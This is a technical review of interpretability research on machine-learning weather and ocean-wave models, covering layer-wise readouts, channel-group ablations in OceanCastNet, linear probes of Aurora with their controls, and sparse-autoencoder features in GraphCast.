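The processor contributed less to the forecast than one might expect. With no processor layers at all, the encoder and decoder reduced the error for most variables to 30–70% of the error of a persistence forecast in GraphCast, 50–85% in Aurora and 60–80% in ArchesWeather. The last range isn't directly comparable, because persistence is less accurate over ArchesWeather's 24-hour step than over six hours. No single processor layer reduced the error by as much. The changes in z500 that the encoder and decoder predicted on their own had a correlation with those in the full forecast of 0.82 in GraphCast and 0.61 in each of the other two models. For temperature at two metres, the correlation was 0.94 in GraphCast and about 0.45 in the others, perhaps because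 only GraphCast receives incoming sunlight as an input. Beylich and colleagues suggest that two successive input states, the surrounding grid points, the location and the time are enough to predict regular patterns such as travelling waves and the daily cycle of temperature.

The encoder's contribution stays in the running total all the way to the decoder, which complicates the choice of layer. If removing a feature after layer 8 makes the forecast worse, layers 9 to 16 may have used the feature, or they may have ignored it while the decoder used the encoder's contribution directly. Repeating the removal after layer 16, along a direction fitted there, tests the decoder alone. If the forecast worsens about as much, there is little reason to think that layers 9 to 16 needed the feature.

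The processor layers then refine this first forecast. The average loss fell with every block except one in Aurora, and the gains were largest at the start of each stage. Forecasts of sea-level pressure and z500 improved quickly in the earliest layers, while forecasts of specific humidity improved most towards the end.

The refinements also shrink in magnitude and spatial extent. In one GraphCast forecast over Europe and the North Atlantic, the first layers changed the 500 hPa geopotential (z500) by up to about 300 m² s⁻², and the late layers by about 40. Beylich and colleagues measured extent by the power-weighted average wavenumber of each layer's change, which is higher for finer detail. For z500, it rose from 13 to 71 through GraphCast, from 27 to 107 through Aurora and from 12 to 25 through ArchesWeather. In GraphCast, that corresponds to highs and lows about 1,500 km across at first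 and under 300 km at the end. In Aurora and ArchesWeather, the progression partly restarts at each new stage. Craig and colleagues also found that GraphCast and Aurora change large scales first. They measured this in the hidden states themselves, which makes it less likely that the translators created the trend.

Early layers are therefore a reasonable place to look for the planet's largest waves, and late layers for small-scale humidity. Some features span several layers. GraphCast's early layers represented wind changes along the fronts south of Greenland, and several later layers strengthened that representation. If an experimenter removes a front feature at one layer, later layers could rebuild it.

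With cyclones, the choice of layer can even change which moment is being tested. Liu and colleagues took the sparse-autoencoder feature that best marked cyclones at each layer and compared its activity with the storms' positions at the time of the input and six hours later. Up to layer 7, the features matched the present position at least as well as the future one, but from layer 8 on they matched the future position better. For the pressure pattern, the switch came one layer later. Layer 8 is also where MacMillan and Ouellette found their cyclone feature. Removing such a feature at layer 3 probably deletes information about where the storm is, while removing one at layer 14 deletes part of the forecast.

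All of this describes only what is available at each layer, because a translator is itself a trained readout. If a layer stores information along a direction that no later layer uses, $W_i$ can still rotate it into a form the decoder can use, even though the network itself never does this. Beylich and colleagues fitted the translator to the model's own final state rather than to the true weather. This makes the translator less likely to learn things the model doesn't compute, but doesn't rule it out.

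Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that most affect the translated prediction also affect a language model's own output. They searched for these directions, then ablated each one in the real network. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89 across directions, and no direction had a large effect on the translated prediction but little effect on the model's output. Beylich and colleagues report no such test for weather models, but it would be well worth running because it needs only the existing translators and a set of ablations.

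Poor decoding from an early layer is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that a linear map can't extract. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, built a readout for language models that uses the network's own MLPs instead of a linear map. In GPT-2-XL, its error fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, while the paper's linear readouts did not reach that level even at the last layer.

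### Blocks of channels in an ocean-wave model

Searching for directions is laborious, so researchers may instead test larger units that the architecture already defines. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Glass-Box Framework for Interpreting Source-Term–Related Functional Modules*, did this with OceanCastNet, which forecasts the height, period and direction of ocean waves from recent waves and from past and future winds. The network has 12 processor blocks and 768 channels, divided into 8 groups of 96. Each block first mixes information across space, separately within each group, and then passes all 768 channels through an MLP that mixes the groups.

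Physical wave models track the energy of waves as the waves travel. Wind adds energy, breaking and other dissipation remove it, and interactions between waves move it from one wavelength to another. Zhang and colleagues propose that OceanCastNet has learned to divide its computation in much the same way. To test this, they set one group at a time to zero in all 12 blocks. They compared the model's average output with and without the group over 146 samples from 2020, and also ran 32 ten-day forecasts.

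| Group removed | Change in the ten-day forecasts | Process that Zhang and colleagues assign |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Heights cluster near 1 m and periods near 4–6 s; directions crowd into one quadrant | Propagation and climatology |
| 3 | Waves above 4 m disappear; the commonest periods fall from 8–10 s to 6–8 s | Wind input |
| 1 | Waves get higher; the commonest periods rise to 12 s or more | Dissipation |
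| 5 | Periods above 10 s disappear; heights change little and directions hardly at all | Long-period swell and its coupling to wind-driven waves |
| 1 and 4 | Much the same collapse as for Group 4 alone | Dissipation and propagation together |

Removing Group 5 did far less damage than removing Group 4, although both removals zeroed 96 channels in every block, so zeroing that many channels does not in itself severely damage the model. Zeroing a group in every block also stops later blocks from rebuilding it, the way BERT's layers rebuilt deleted part-of-speech information. But the experiment doesn't show at which depth the group matters.

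The physical labels have weaker support. The strongest case is for linking Group 3 to wind input. Without Group 3, the average sea was unusually calm in the storm tracks. When Zhang and colleagues imposed a uniform wind over the whole ocean, the group's share of the decoded wave height was near zero or negative at wind speeds up to 7.5 m/s, then rose to over 35% at higher speeds. The full model's wave heights also followed a standard curve for a fully developed sea, but this is evidence about OceanCastNet as a whole, not Group 3. Removing Group 3 under each of these winds would test whether the waves stop growing without it. Zhang and colleagues describe that experiment for Group 1 but not for Group 3.

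Other results fit the wind label less well. Waves raised by local wind usually have shorter periods than swell, which is waves that have travelled away from a storm. Cutting off the wind's energy should therefore leave longer periods, at least until the old swell dies out, but removing Group 3 shortened them. Removing Group 4 also eliminated the highest waves and shortened the periods, but more severely. In the ten-day statistics for height and period, the "propagation" and "wind" groups therefore differ mainly in the size of their effects.

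Group 4 also contributes the most to the decoded wave height, 17.5% by the last block, compared with 12.5% if the groups contributed equally, so removing it is likely to do the most damage whatever it contributes. A test of propagation would have to measure something more specific, such as whether swell from a distant storm arrives late or in the wrong place.

The dissipation label has a simpler rival, which comes from zeroing and averaging. OceanCastNet's decoder is linear, so its output is a sum of contributions from the groups:

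$$y = \sum_g D_g h_g + c$$

where $h_g$ is the final state of group $g$, $D_g$ is the part of the decoder that acts on it, and $c$ is a constant. Zeroing group $g$ just before the decoder changes the average output by $-D_g \bar h_g$, where $\bar h_g$ is the group's average state. The change doesn't depend at all on how the group varies from day to day. A group that held the same values every day, and so had no information about the weather, could shift the average enormously. A group that tracked every storm but averaged to zero would appear to do nothing.

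If Group 1 normally contributes a negative amount to wave height, zeroing it will raise the waves whether or not it has anything to do with dissipation. Under uniform winds, removing it raised the waves at every speed from 0 to 20 m/s. Zhang and colleagues call the group a constant brake in their results but a "state-dependent" operator in their abstract. A constant offset would explain the constant brake just as well. The experiments zeroed the group in every block, which also alters the other groups, so the formula is not exact for these experiments, but the ambiguity remains. Replacing the group with its average state instead of zero would remove most of that ambiguity.

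Averaging also undermines the evidence that Group 4 holds a climatology. The researchers averaged that group's contribution over a year of samples, decoded it alone, and got a static map of coastlines and typical swell, but almost anything averaged over a year looks like a climatology.

Zhang and colleagues compare each damaged model only with the intact one. They do not report its error against observed or reanalysed waves, or the effect of removing randomly chosen channels, so none of the channel groups has met the definition of load-bearing. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran the random-removal control on image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They divided the neurons into clusters, removed each cluster, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing 19 random sets of the same size in the same layer. In one network, ResNet18, unusually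 many clusters were highly important, but the average cluster was slightly less important than a random set. The equivalent for OceanCastNet is to zero 19 random sets of 96 channels in all 12 blocks. If Group 4 were no different from a random set, there would be a one in 20 chance that zeroing it did more damage than zeroing any of the 19.

A random set would take about 12 channels from each group, though, which would break up the groups that the architecture keeps together. The other seven groups are a useful second comparison, but Zhang and colleagues describe ten-day ablations for only three of them.

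It is also unclear whether the groups mean anything outside this one trained network. *Review of "A Glass-Box Framework for Interpreting Source-Term–Related Functional Modules"*, a referee's report on the preprint, points out that the division into eight comes from the architecture and that the roles might change if the model were retrained. The wind group need not be number 3 again, because swapping two groups along with all their weights would leave the forecasts identical. More importantly, a retrained model might not have a wind group at all. The channels have no obvious reason to separate so neatly, since all eight groups start with much the same emphasis on current wave height and future wind, and the MLP mixes them in every block.

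The referee also proposes testing the labels without retraining. Reanalyses such as ERA5 separate local wind-driven waves from swell, so the researchers could compare how much removing a group harms the forecast in regions where each type dominates. If Group 3 supplies the wind's energy, removing it should do the most harm where local wind-driven waves dominate. If removing it harms forecasts of swell in calm seas just as much, the label is wrong.

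## Training a linear probe and judging its score

The usual way to find a direction for a property in a chosen layer is to train a linear probe there. *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2025) reports probes for three yes-or-no properties: whether a patch of the map is land, whether it is extremely hot for its location, and whether the air above it is unstable enough for thunderstorms. The probes were right between 95.7% and 99.9% of the time. Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how rare each property is and how well a much simpler readout would have done.

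### Labels, loss and class balance

A probe needs a label for every hidden state it trains on. Richards and Balan labelled patches of four by four grid points, one degree on a side, mostly from ERA5. In an earlier blog post by Richards, *aurora encoder latent space* (2025), a patch counts as land if land covers more than half of it, and as extremely hot if its temperature at two metres exceeds a high percentile for that part of Europe. The instability label comes from the K-index, a guide to thunderstorm risk that combines temperature $T$ and dew point $T_d$ at three pressure levels:

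$$K = (T_{850} - T_{500}) + T_{d,850} - (T_{700} - T_{d,700})$$

Aurora receives nearly everything needed to compute these labels. The land–sea mask and the temperature are inputs, and the dew point follows from temperature and humidity. Only the heat thresholds come from elsewhere. A good score is therefore less surprising than it would be for a quantity outside the inputs. *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (2025) tests that harder case and reports that small nonlinear decoders on a frozen Aurora predicted new hydrological and energy variables fairly accurately.

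Given hidden states $h_i$ with labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1, the probe's probability of a "yes" is $p_i = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)})$. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize the logistic loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{y_i}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is small when the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The last term penalizes large weights. This penalty can change the probe's direction, so the researcher should choose $\lambda$ on separate validation data. For a numerical quantity such as humidity, squared error replaces the logistic loss.

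The class weights $c_1$ and $c_0$ matter when a property is rare. If both are 1, the few positive cases barely affect the loss, and the probe mostly predicts "no". Setting $c_1 = 1/(2\pi)$ and $c_0 = 1/(2(1-\pi))$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive cases, makes the two classes count equally. In a well-calibrated probe, this balancing mainly raises $b$ by $\log((1-\pi)/\pi)$. When 3.4% of cases are positive, the balanced probe predicts "yes" wherever the unbalanced one would give a probability above 3.4%, rather than above 50%. It finds more of the rare cases and raises more false alarms. The direction $w$ may hardly change, so balancing affects the reported score more than it affects a later ablation.

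### Why a random split flatters the probe

Weather one degree away or six hours later is often nearly the same, so a random split puts near copies of the test cases into the training data. Richards's blog post contains both a good split and a bad one. In the good one, Richards trained a probe to tell land from sea on three quarters of the globe and tested it on the remaining longitudes, 120° to 210°, which include much of East Asia and Australia. The probe scored 99.87% on a single date.

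For the heat probe, Richards pooled ten states from five heatwave days and randomly assigned 80% of the European patches to training. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 2,496 patches, 71 of them above the 99th percentile, of which the probe found 55. An inland test patch has four immediate neighbours on the map and a counterpart six hours earlier or later. The chance that none of these five was in the training set is $0.2^5$, or about one in 3,000. The 71 hot patches also come from only a few hot spells, so they are far from independent.

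Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, measured how much the split can affect the score. They used frozen hidden states from Prithvi WxC, a weather model developed by NASA and IBM, to predict how many customers in a US county would lose power on a given day. For comparison, they made the same predictions from a short list of ERA5 variables. They used a set of decision trees rather than a linear probe, but the problem is the same. The table gives the average error in customers.

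| Test data | Readout from hidden states | Readout from ERA5 variables |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 1,720 | 1,807 |
| One whole state held out | 2,530 | 2,186 |
| One whole outage event held out | 3,347 | 2,766 |

With a random split, the hidden states looked slightly better than the plain weather variables. With whole events held out, the hidden states' error nearly doubled, and they did clearly worse than the weather variables. Essus and colleagues suggest that the trees overfitted, since each location has 2,560 hidden-state values. Some of the increase in error must also reflect real differences between storms, which no split can remove.

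Researchers should hold out whole blocks of time when testing a probe, preferably different years. If they claim that the probe works anywhere, they should also hold out whole regions. For a probe that distinguishes land from sea, only holding out regions matters, because land is in the same place on every date. The same rules apply when the readout is a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, and when researchers refit a probe after an ablation to check that the information is gone.

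### Raw inputs and untrained networks

Dravilas, Stoicescu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Weather Fronts from Satellite Observations*, ran two of the most useful controls. Their network is not a forecaster. It finds weather fronts in infrared satellite images, using an architecture adapted from Aurora's. They froze it and fitted linear probes for ERA5 quantities that it had never received, training on earlier years and testing on 2024. Then they fitted the same probes to the raw satellite input and to untrained copies of the network. Subtracting their reported gains gives these values of $R^2$:

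| Quantity | Raw input | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Moisture | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Pressure and geopotential | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Training the network raised the temperature and wind scores by nearly the same amount. Temperature has by far the best score because about four fifths of it was available without any training, whereas most of the score for wind, which is the lowest, came from training. A reader who saw only the last column would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network had learned a lot about temperature and little about wind.

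Dravilas and colleagues also checked that their method could work by probing for two of the network's own input channels. This gave an $R^2$ of about 0.99, so the low score for wind is not caused by a broken probe. To get error bars, they resampled the test data in blocks of 20 consecutive times, or five days of six-hourly data. Resampling single times would have treated nearly identical times as independent and made the error bars too narrow.

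The raw-input control is fair only if its probe gets all the input that the hidden state is computed from. For a GraphCast node, that is nearly 19,000 numbers. For the surface part of Aurora's encoder, it is 224 numbers (seven variables at two times on 16 grid points), which the encoder expands to 512.

Subtracting one score from another can also hide something. Suppose that $y = a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and vary equally. If a linear readout can get only $a$ from the raw inputs and only $b$ from the hidden state, both probes score 0.5 and the difference is zero. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by giving the baseline $B$ to both probes:

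$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B;\,h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\,0])$$

In the example, the gain is 0.5. A hidden state can't contain information that the network's inputs lack, so a gain means the network has put some of the information in its inputs into a form a linear readout can use.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with probes that read each word's part of speech from a language model's hidden states. The control task gives each distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. Grammar can't predict these labels, so the probe has to recognize words and memorize their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

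A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved the real score but made the probe much better at memorizing. This is one reason to prefer linear probes. Another is that they supply a direction to ablate.

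*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two controls for positions in a language model's reasoning that carry over well to weather models, where places on a map are the counterpart of words. In the first, each map patch gets one fixed random label, and the probe trains on some dates and is scored on others. The probe can succeed only by identifying the patch. In the second, the researcher shuffles the real labels among the dates at each patch, which preserves how often each place is hot but breaks the link with that day's weather. Shuffling whole days together is best because it preserves the shape of each heatwave.

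The European heat probe could realistically be memorizing places. Europe had 1,248 patches in each state, and the probe had 513 adjustable numbers. A linear classifier can typically fit random labels on about twice as many points as it has adjustable numbers, or about 1,000 here, so the probe might come close to memorizing an arbitrary map of Europe. It could not memorize an arbitrary map of the whole globe, which has 64,800 patches.

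However, a high control score does not necessarily mean that the probe learned the labels without help from the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control tasks assume the hidden states contain nothing that helps with the random labels. Aurora's hidden states contain the position of each patch, which does help. In either case, if a probe does as well on the location control as on the weather task, its score does not show that it detects the weather.

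Some studies shuffle all the labels. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), for example, reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled targets. This gives a useful baseline, but it can't reveal leakage between the training and test sets, because shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring examples' labels that the leakage depends on.

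### The present state as a control for forecasts

If a researcher claims that a hidden state contains a forecast, the probe also has to beat one that predicts future weather from present weather. Today's rain is a fair guide to tomorrow's, so a probe can decode some future weather from a state that contains no forecast.

*Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (Anirudh, Sandeep and Kodamana, 2026) ran this control on a small model of the South Asian monsoon. The model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict its own encoding of future weather instead of the weather itself. It takes in five days of humidity, wind, geopotential and outgoing heat radiation, but no rainfall, and produces a hidden state for each of the next seven days. The researchers froze the model and trained linear probes to read each day's average rainfall from that day's predicted state, $\hat z_{t+d}$.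 The control probe predicted the same rainfall from the present state, $z_t$. They kept the test years, 2018 to 2025, separate from the training years.

| Days ahead | $R^2$ from predicted state | $R^2$ from present state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| All seven days together | 0.17 | 0.08 |

At one day ahead, the present state accounts for most of the score. The overall advantage of the predicted states is 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.18. Of the individual days, only the first has an interval that excludes zero. An untrained copy of the network scored 0.05 overall, so training helped too, though the untrained copy reached 0.10 by the seventh day.

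The control is a little too weak to support Anirudh and colleagues' conclusion that the model is predicting and not just re-encoding the present. The encoder processes each day separately, so $z_t$ describes only the last of the five input days, whereas the predicted states are computed from all five. Part of their advantage could come from information about whether the rain clouds had been growing or shrinking. A control probe given all five days' states would settle whether it does.

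The equivalent test for GraphCast is to train one probe on a late layer and another on the encoder's output to predict the pressure six hours ahead, then compare their scores. The encoder's output already contains some information about the future, since GraphCast's decoder can turn it into a fair forecast, so the comparison would measure what the processor adds.

### What Aurora's probe scores amount to

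Richards and Balan's hidden states come from ten consecutive six-hourly steps in July 2024, which together cover less than three days. They don't report how they split the data or any of the controls above. They do report precision $q$, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that were right, and recall $r$, the share of true cases that it found. Together with the accuracy $A$, these determine how rare the property was. If a share $\pi$ of the patches is positive, the probe misses $\pi(1-r)$ and raises $\pi r(1-q)/q$ false alarms. The two must add up to the total error, $1 - A$, so

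$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{1 - 2r + r/q}$$

For heat above the 99th percentile, the accuracy was 98.99%, the precision 89.19% and the recall 79.51%. This gives $\pi = 0.0101/0.301$, or about 3.4%. Always answering "no", without using the hidden state, would have been about 96.6% accurate. The table below gives the same calculation for the other thresholds, and its last column is the share of the constant answer's errors that the probe eliminated.

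| Property | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Implied share of positives (%) | Best constant answer (%) | Errors eliminated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 75th percentile | 95.71 | 95.12 | 50 | 50 | 91 |
| Heat, 90th percentile | 97.19 | 91.52 | 19 | 81 | 85 |
| Heat, 95th percentile | 97.76 | 88.37 | 10 | 90 | 78 |
| Heat, 99th percentile | 98.99 | 79.51 | 3.4 | 96.6 | 70 |
| K-index, lower threshold | 98.83 | 98.18 | 33 | 67 | 96 |
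| K-index, higher threshold | 99.27 | 92.07 | 5 | 95 | 86 |

As extreme heat becomes rarer, the probe's accuracy rises but it gets worse by every other measure. The probe still does much better than always giving the same answer, so extreme heat can be decoded on these dates if the split was sound.

Richards and Balan interpret the falling recall as a limitation of Aurora, and write in a later abstract, *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora’s Encoder* (2026), that the encoder "underestimates rare extremes". But recall depends on where the probe sets its threshold, and the blog post's code used no class weights. Rare cases also tend to lie closer to the cutoff. If temperature follows a bell curve, the hottest half of cases exceed their cutoff by 0.8 standard deviations on average, but the hottest 3.4% exceed theirs by only 0.4. A readout that was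 equally precise at all temperatures would therefore miss a larger share of the rare cases. A measure that doesn't depend on a threshold would be more informative, such as the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Anirudh and colleagues report a value of 0.67 on this measure for a probe that detects heavy rain, where guessing would give 0.5.

The land–sea score of 99.89% is the most impressive but the least informative, because the land–sea mask is one of the encoder's inputs. The label is the mask averaged over a patch and cut off at one half, so a linear probe on the raw inputs could weight the 16 mask values equally and be right essentially every time. The result therefore shows that the encoder kept something it was given. The train–test split was probably fair. The published scores imply that about 22% of the test patches were land, compared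 with about a third of all patches on such a grid, which would fit the Pacific-centred test region described in the blog post.

Richards and Balan also conclude that Aurora "heavily relies on this feature", the land-sea mask. Their evidence is that the average land patch and the average sea patch were 5.87 apart along the probe's direction, the largest distance for any property. Like a probe's score, this distance does not depend on the later layers. Aurora may well rely on the mask, since land heats and cools much faster than sea, but the probe is not evidence that it does.

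They also argue that Aurora is more sensitive to severe heat, because the distance grows from 1.58 at the 75th percentile to 5.51 at the 99th. Some growth is inevitable because, on a bell curve, the averages on either side of the cutoff are 1.6 standard deviations apart when the cutoff splits the cases in half and 2.3 apart when only 3.4% lie above it. The rest could reflect differences between the fitted directions.

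### Seasons, storms and masked pixels

In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic studied the small version of Aurora. For each day in 2005, they summarized the hidden states over the United States by their average and spread, then looked for the directions along which the days differed most. The leading direction accounted for 24% of the variance and separated summer from winter. Storm days, with winds of at least 24 m/s, did not form a separate group, but there were only 17 of them to compare with 30 calm days.

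The seasonal result needs the same controls as the land–sea probe. The encoder adds the date to the hidden states, and the temperature inputs alone would distinguish January from July, so even an untrained copy of Aurora might separate the seasons.

The failure to separate storms is weak evidence that Aurora doesn't represent them. The leading directions are those with the most variance, and a feature can matter without varying much overall. Averaging over the region also dilutes the signal, since a storm 500 km in radius covers only about 5% of it. Training a probe on the same days wouldn't have helped much. Each day's summary has hundreds of numbers, so with only 47 days some linear boundary would almost certainly separate the storms perfectly, but the same would be true of any random division of those days. Only a test on storms left out of training could show whether the probe had found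 a real difference, and 17 storms are very few for that.

Kasteleyn and Lucic also studied the Great Storm of 1987, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the hidden states over a target region, here Europe, and passes shares of their values back through the layers to estimate how much each input pixel contributed. The researchers masked the 1% of pixels in the North Atlantic sector with the highest relevance and compared the effect on Aurora's sea-level pressure forecast with that of masking random pixels:

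$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(X_{\text{relevant masked}}),\, f(X)\big)}{\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(X_{\text{random masked}}),\, f(X)\big)} = 3.31$$

This is a ratio of squared differences, so the typical change in pressure was about 1.8 times as large. Both terms measure the distance from Aurora's unmasked forecast $f(X)$, not from the actual weather, so the result shows that the forecast changed more, but not whether it got worse. The result also comes from only one storm, and random pixels are an easy comparison because most of them fall on quieter weather. Masking the storm's centre might have changed the forecast as much.

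Even a stronger version of this experiment would not test an internal feature, because masking a pixel changes every feature the network computes from it. In the made-up network that stores both pressure and vorticity but forecasts from pressure alone, masking a storm in the input would erase both and change the forecast a great deal. An experimenter might mistake this for evidence that the forecast uses vorticity. Testing the feature itself requires editing the hidden state while leaving the input unchanged.

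Replacing a model's inputs can also understate how much useful information they contain. Dravilas and colleagues trained a second front detector on ERA5 fields as well as satellite images, then replaced one group of fields at a time with values from another date. The detector's score, which measures agreement with forecasters' charts on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.575 with all the fields intact. It fell by 0.31 when they replaced moisture and by 0.21 when they replaced winds, but by only 0.04 when they replaced temperature. Yet a new detector trained on satellite images plus only temperature, pressure and geopotential scored 0.534, compared with 0.402 for satellite images alone and 0.540 for satellite images plus moisture. The full detector could apparently get much of the same information from its other inputs.

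## Finding candidate features with sparse autoencoders and checking their labels

A probe can find only properties for which the researcher already has labels. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions from unlabeled hidden states, and the researcher then tries to work out what each one represents. The principal component analysis in Tempest and colleagues' tool also works without labels, but in GraphCast it can give at most 512 directions, all at right angles, and the model may represent more properties than that. The name a researcher gives an autoencoder direction is a guess, and if it is wrong, the researcher will mislabel the result of ablating that direction, even if the ablation is sound.

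### From 512 numbers to 32 active features

MacMillan and Ouellette used a TopK autoencoder, a design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted for large language models. For the hidden state $v$ of one mesh node, it computes

$$\alpha = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha + b$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ and multiplies the result by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which gives one score for each of 4,096 features. TopK keeps the 32 largest scores as the features' activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the 512-dimensional space. The decoder multiplies each of the 32 active features' directions by its activation, sums the results, and adds the offset back. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to bring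 $\hat v$ close to $v$. Every direction has length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could double a direction's length and halve its activations without changing the output, making the size of an activation meaningless.

Training favours patterns that recur, as a small example shows. Suppose the state is $(3, 4)$, there is no offset, and only one feature can be active. With the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the autoencoder does best by keeping the second and reconstructing $(0, 4)$. Adding a third direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, lets it reconstruct the state exactly with an activation of 5. If states like this one are common, giving them their own direction lowers the training loss.

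MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for a single step from each six-hourly ERA5 state between 1979 and 2019 and recorded the node states after layer 8, in the middle of the processor. That gave 2.39 billion examples. The reconstruction error levelled off only with at least 20 years of data. They applied the same autoencoder to each node separately, so a feature that covers a whole storm activates separately at each node. Each feature is active at 0.8% of nodes on average, or about 320 nodes at a time.

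A feature that never reaches the top 32 gets no training signal and stays inactive. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die this way. MacMillan and Ouellette adopted Gao and colleagues' remedy, which trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. A feature counts as dead if it has not been active for 5 million node states. Only the 512 dead features with the highest scores are used in the reconstruction, and a small share of their error is added to the training loss.

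Researchers have to choose how many features a dictionary has and how many may be active, because the data don't determine either number. MacMillan and Ouellette tried dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features, with 16 to 256 active, and found that allowing more active features always improved reconstruction of the states. The best single cyclone features came from the dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 features. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that a larger dictionary may split cyclones among several features, such as one for Atlantic hurricanes and another for Pacific typhoons.

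Good reconstruction also doesn't mean that an autoencoder's directions are the ones the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial states from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. Cyclones occupy roughly one GraphCast node in 10,000, so an autoencoder could reconstruct the model's states well and still have no cyclone feature.

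### A cyclone feature and its score

To look for a tropical cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette fitted a separate logistic probe to each feature. Each probe estimates the probability that a node lies inside a tropical cyclone. Its only input is the feature's activation at that node, so it has only two parameters. The labels came from a crowdsourced dataset of cyclone outlines on weather maps for 2019 to 2021. They weighted the training loss so that nodes inside and outside cyclones had equal total weight.

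The best feature, number 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single entry of the hidden state. F1 combines precision $q$ and recall $r$ as $2qr/(q+r)$. If precision and recall were equal here, 48% of the nodes that the probe flagged would lie in cyclones, and the probe would flag 48% of all cyclone nodes. Averaged over three years, the feature's activation picked out every major cyclone basin. The feature also followed individual storms, such as Hurricane Ida in 2021.

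That comparison probably exaggerates the feature's advantage. With equal class weights, a probe predicts a cyclone far too often for such a rare event, if the score uses the usual cutoff of $p = 0.5$. There are 10,000 other nodes for every cyclone node, so an entry of the hidden state that detected 90% of cyclone nodes and raised false alarms at just 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms per cyclone node, and its F1 would be about 0.02. Feature 3243 avoids this problem largely because TopK sets it to exactly zero at most nodes. Choosing each probe's cutoff to maximize F1 on separate data would be fairer. A comparison with a linear probe on all 512 numbers is also missing, and it matters more. If that probe scored well above 0.48, the single feature would hold only part of the cyclone information that a linear readout can find.

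The results for atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of moist air, fit this explanation. These rivers cover much more of the map than cyclones do, so false alarms matter less, and the best single entry reached an F1 of 0.30, ahead of one of the autoencoders. MacMillan and Ouellette offer a different explanation, that atmospheric rivers correlate strongly with water vapour, and both may be right. They illustrate atmospheric rivers with feature 1820, which followed the transport of vapour during a storm in February 2019, not just the amount of vapour in the air. Lam and colleagues note that this transport can be calculated from wind and humidity, both of which GraphCast receives and predicts.

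Liu and colleagues report that *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) found features that track the intensity of atmospheric rivers and persist through the processor's layers. They also note that the earlier GraphCast studies relied on a single autoencoder per layer.

MacMillan and Ouellette found no feature for atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary high diverts the usual westerly flow; the best F1 was 0.1. Meteorologists usually define blocking by its persistence over several days. GraphCast may not encode it, because its input is only two states six hours apart. Alternatively, the information may be spread over several features, none of which matches the labels on its own. The search tested only one feature at a time, so its results fit either explanation.

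### Sea ice and the untrained network

MacMillan and Ouellette found the sea-ice features without labels by looking for periodic patterns in feature activations. They averaged each feature's activation over the globe and computed how much of its variation occurred at each frequency. The variation peaked at periods of half a day, a day, half a year and a year. Two of the strongly seasonal features, 1710 for the Arctic and 1437 for the Antarctic, matched the ice extents published by the US National Snow and Ice Data Center.

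A seasonal cycle alone could produce that match, so a stricter test would use differences between years, such as the record low in Arctic ice in September 2012. A researcher could subtract the average seasonal cycle from both the feature and the ice extent, then correlate the remainders. A feature that depended only on date and latitude would have no remainder to correlate. If the remainders did correlate, the feature might still represent air temperature near the surface, which GraphCast receives as an input and which is higher in years with less ice. The label "sea ice" would be clearly right only if the feature predicted ice extent better than that temperature does.

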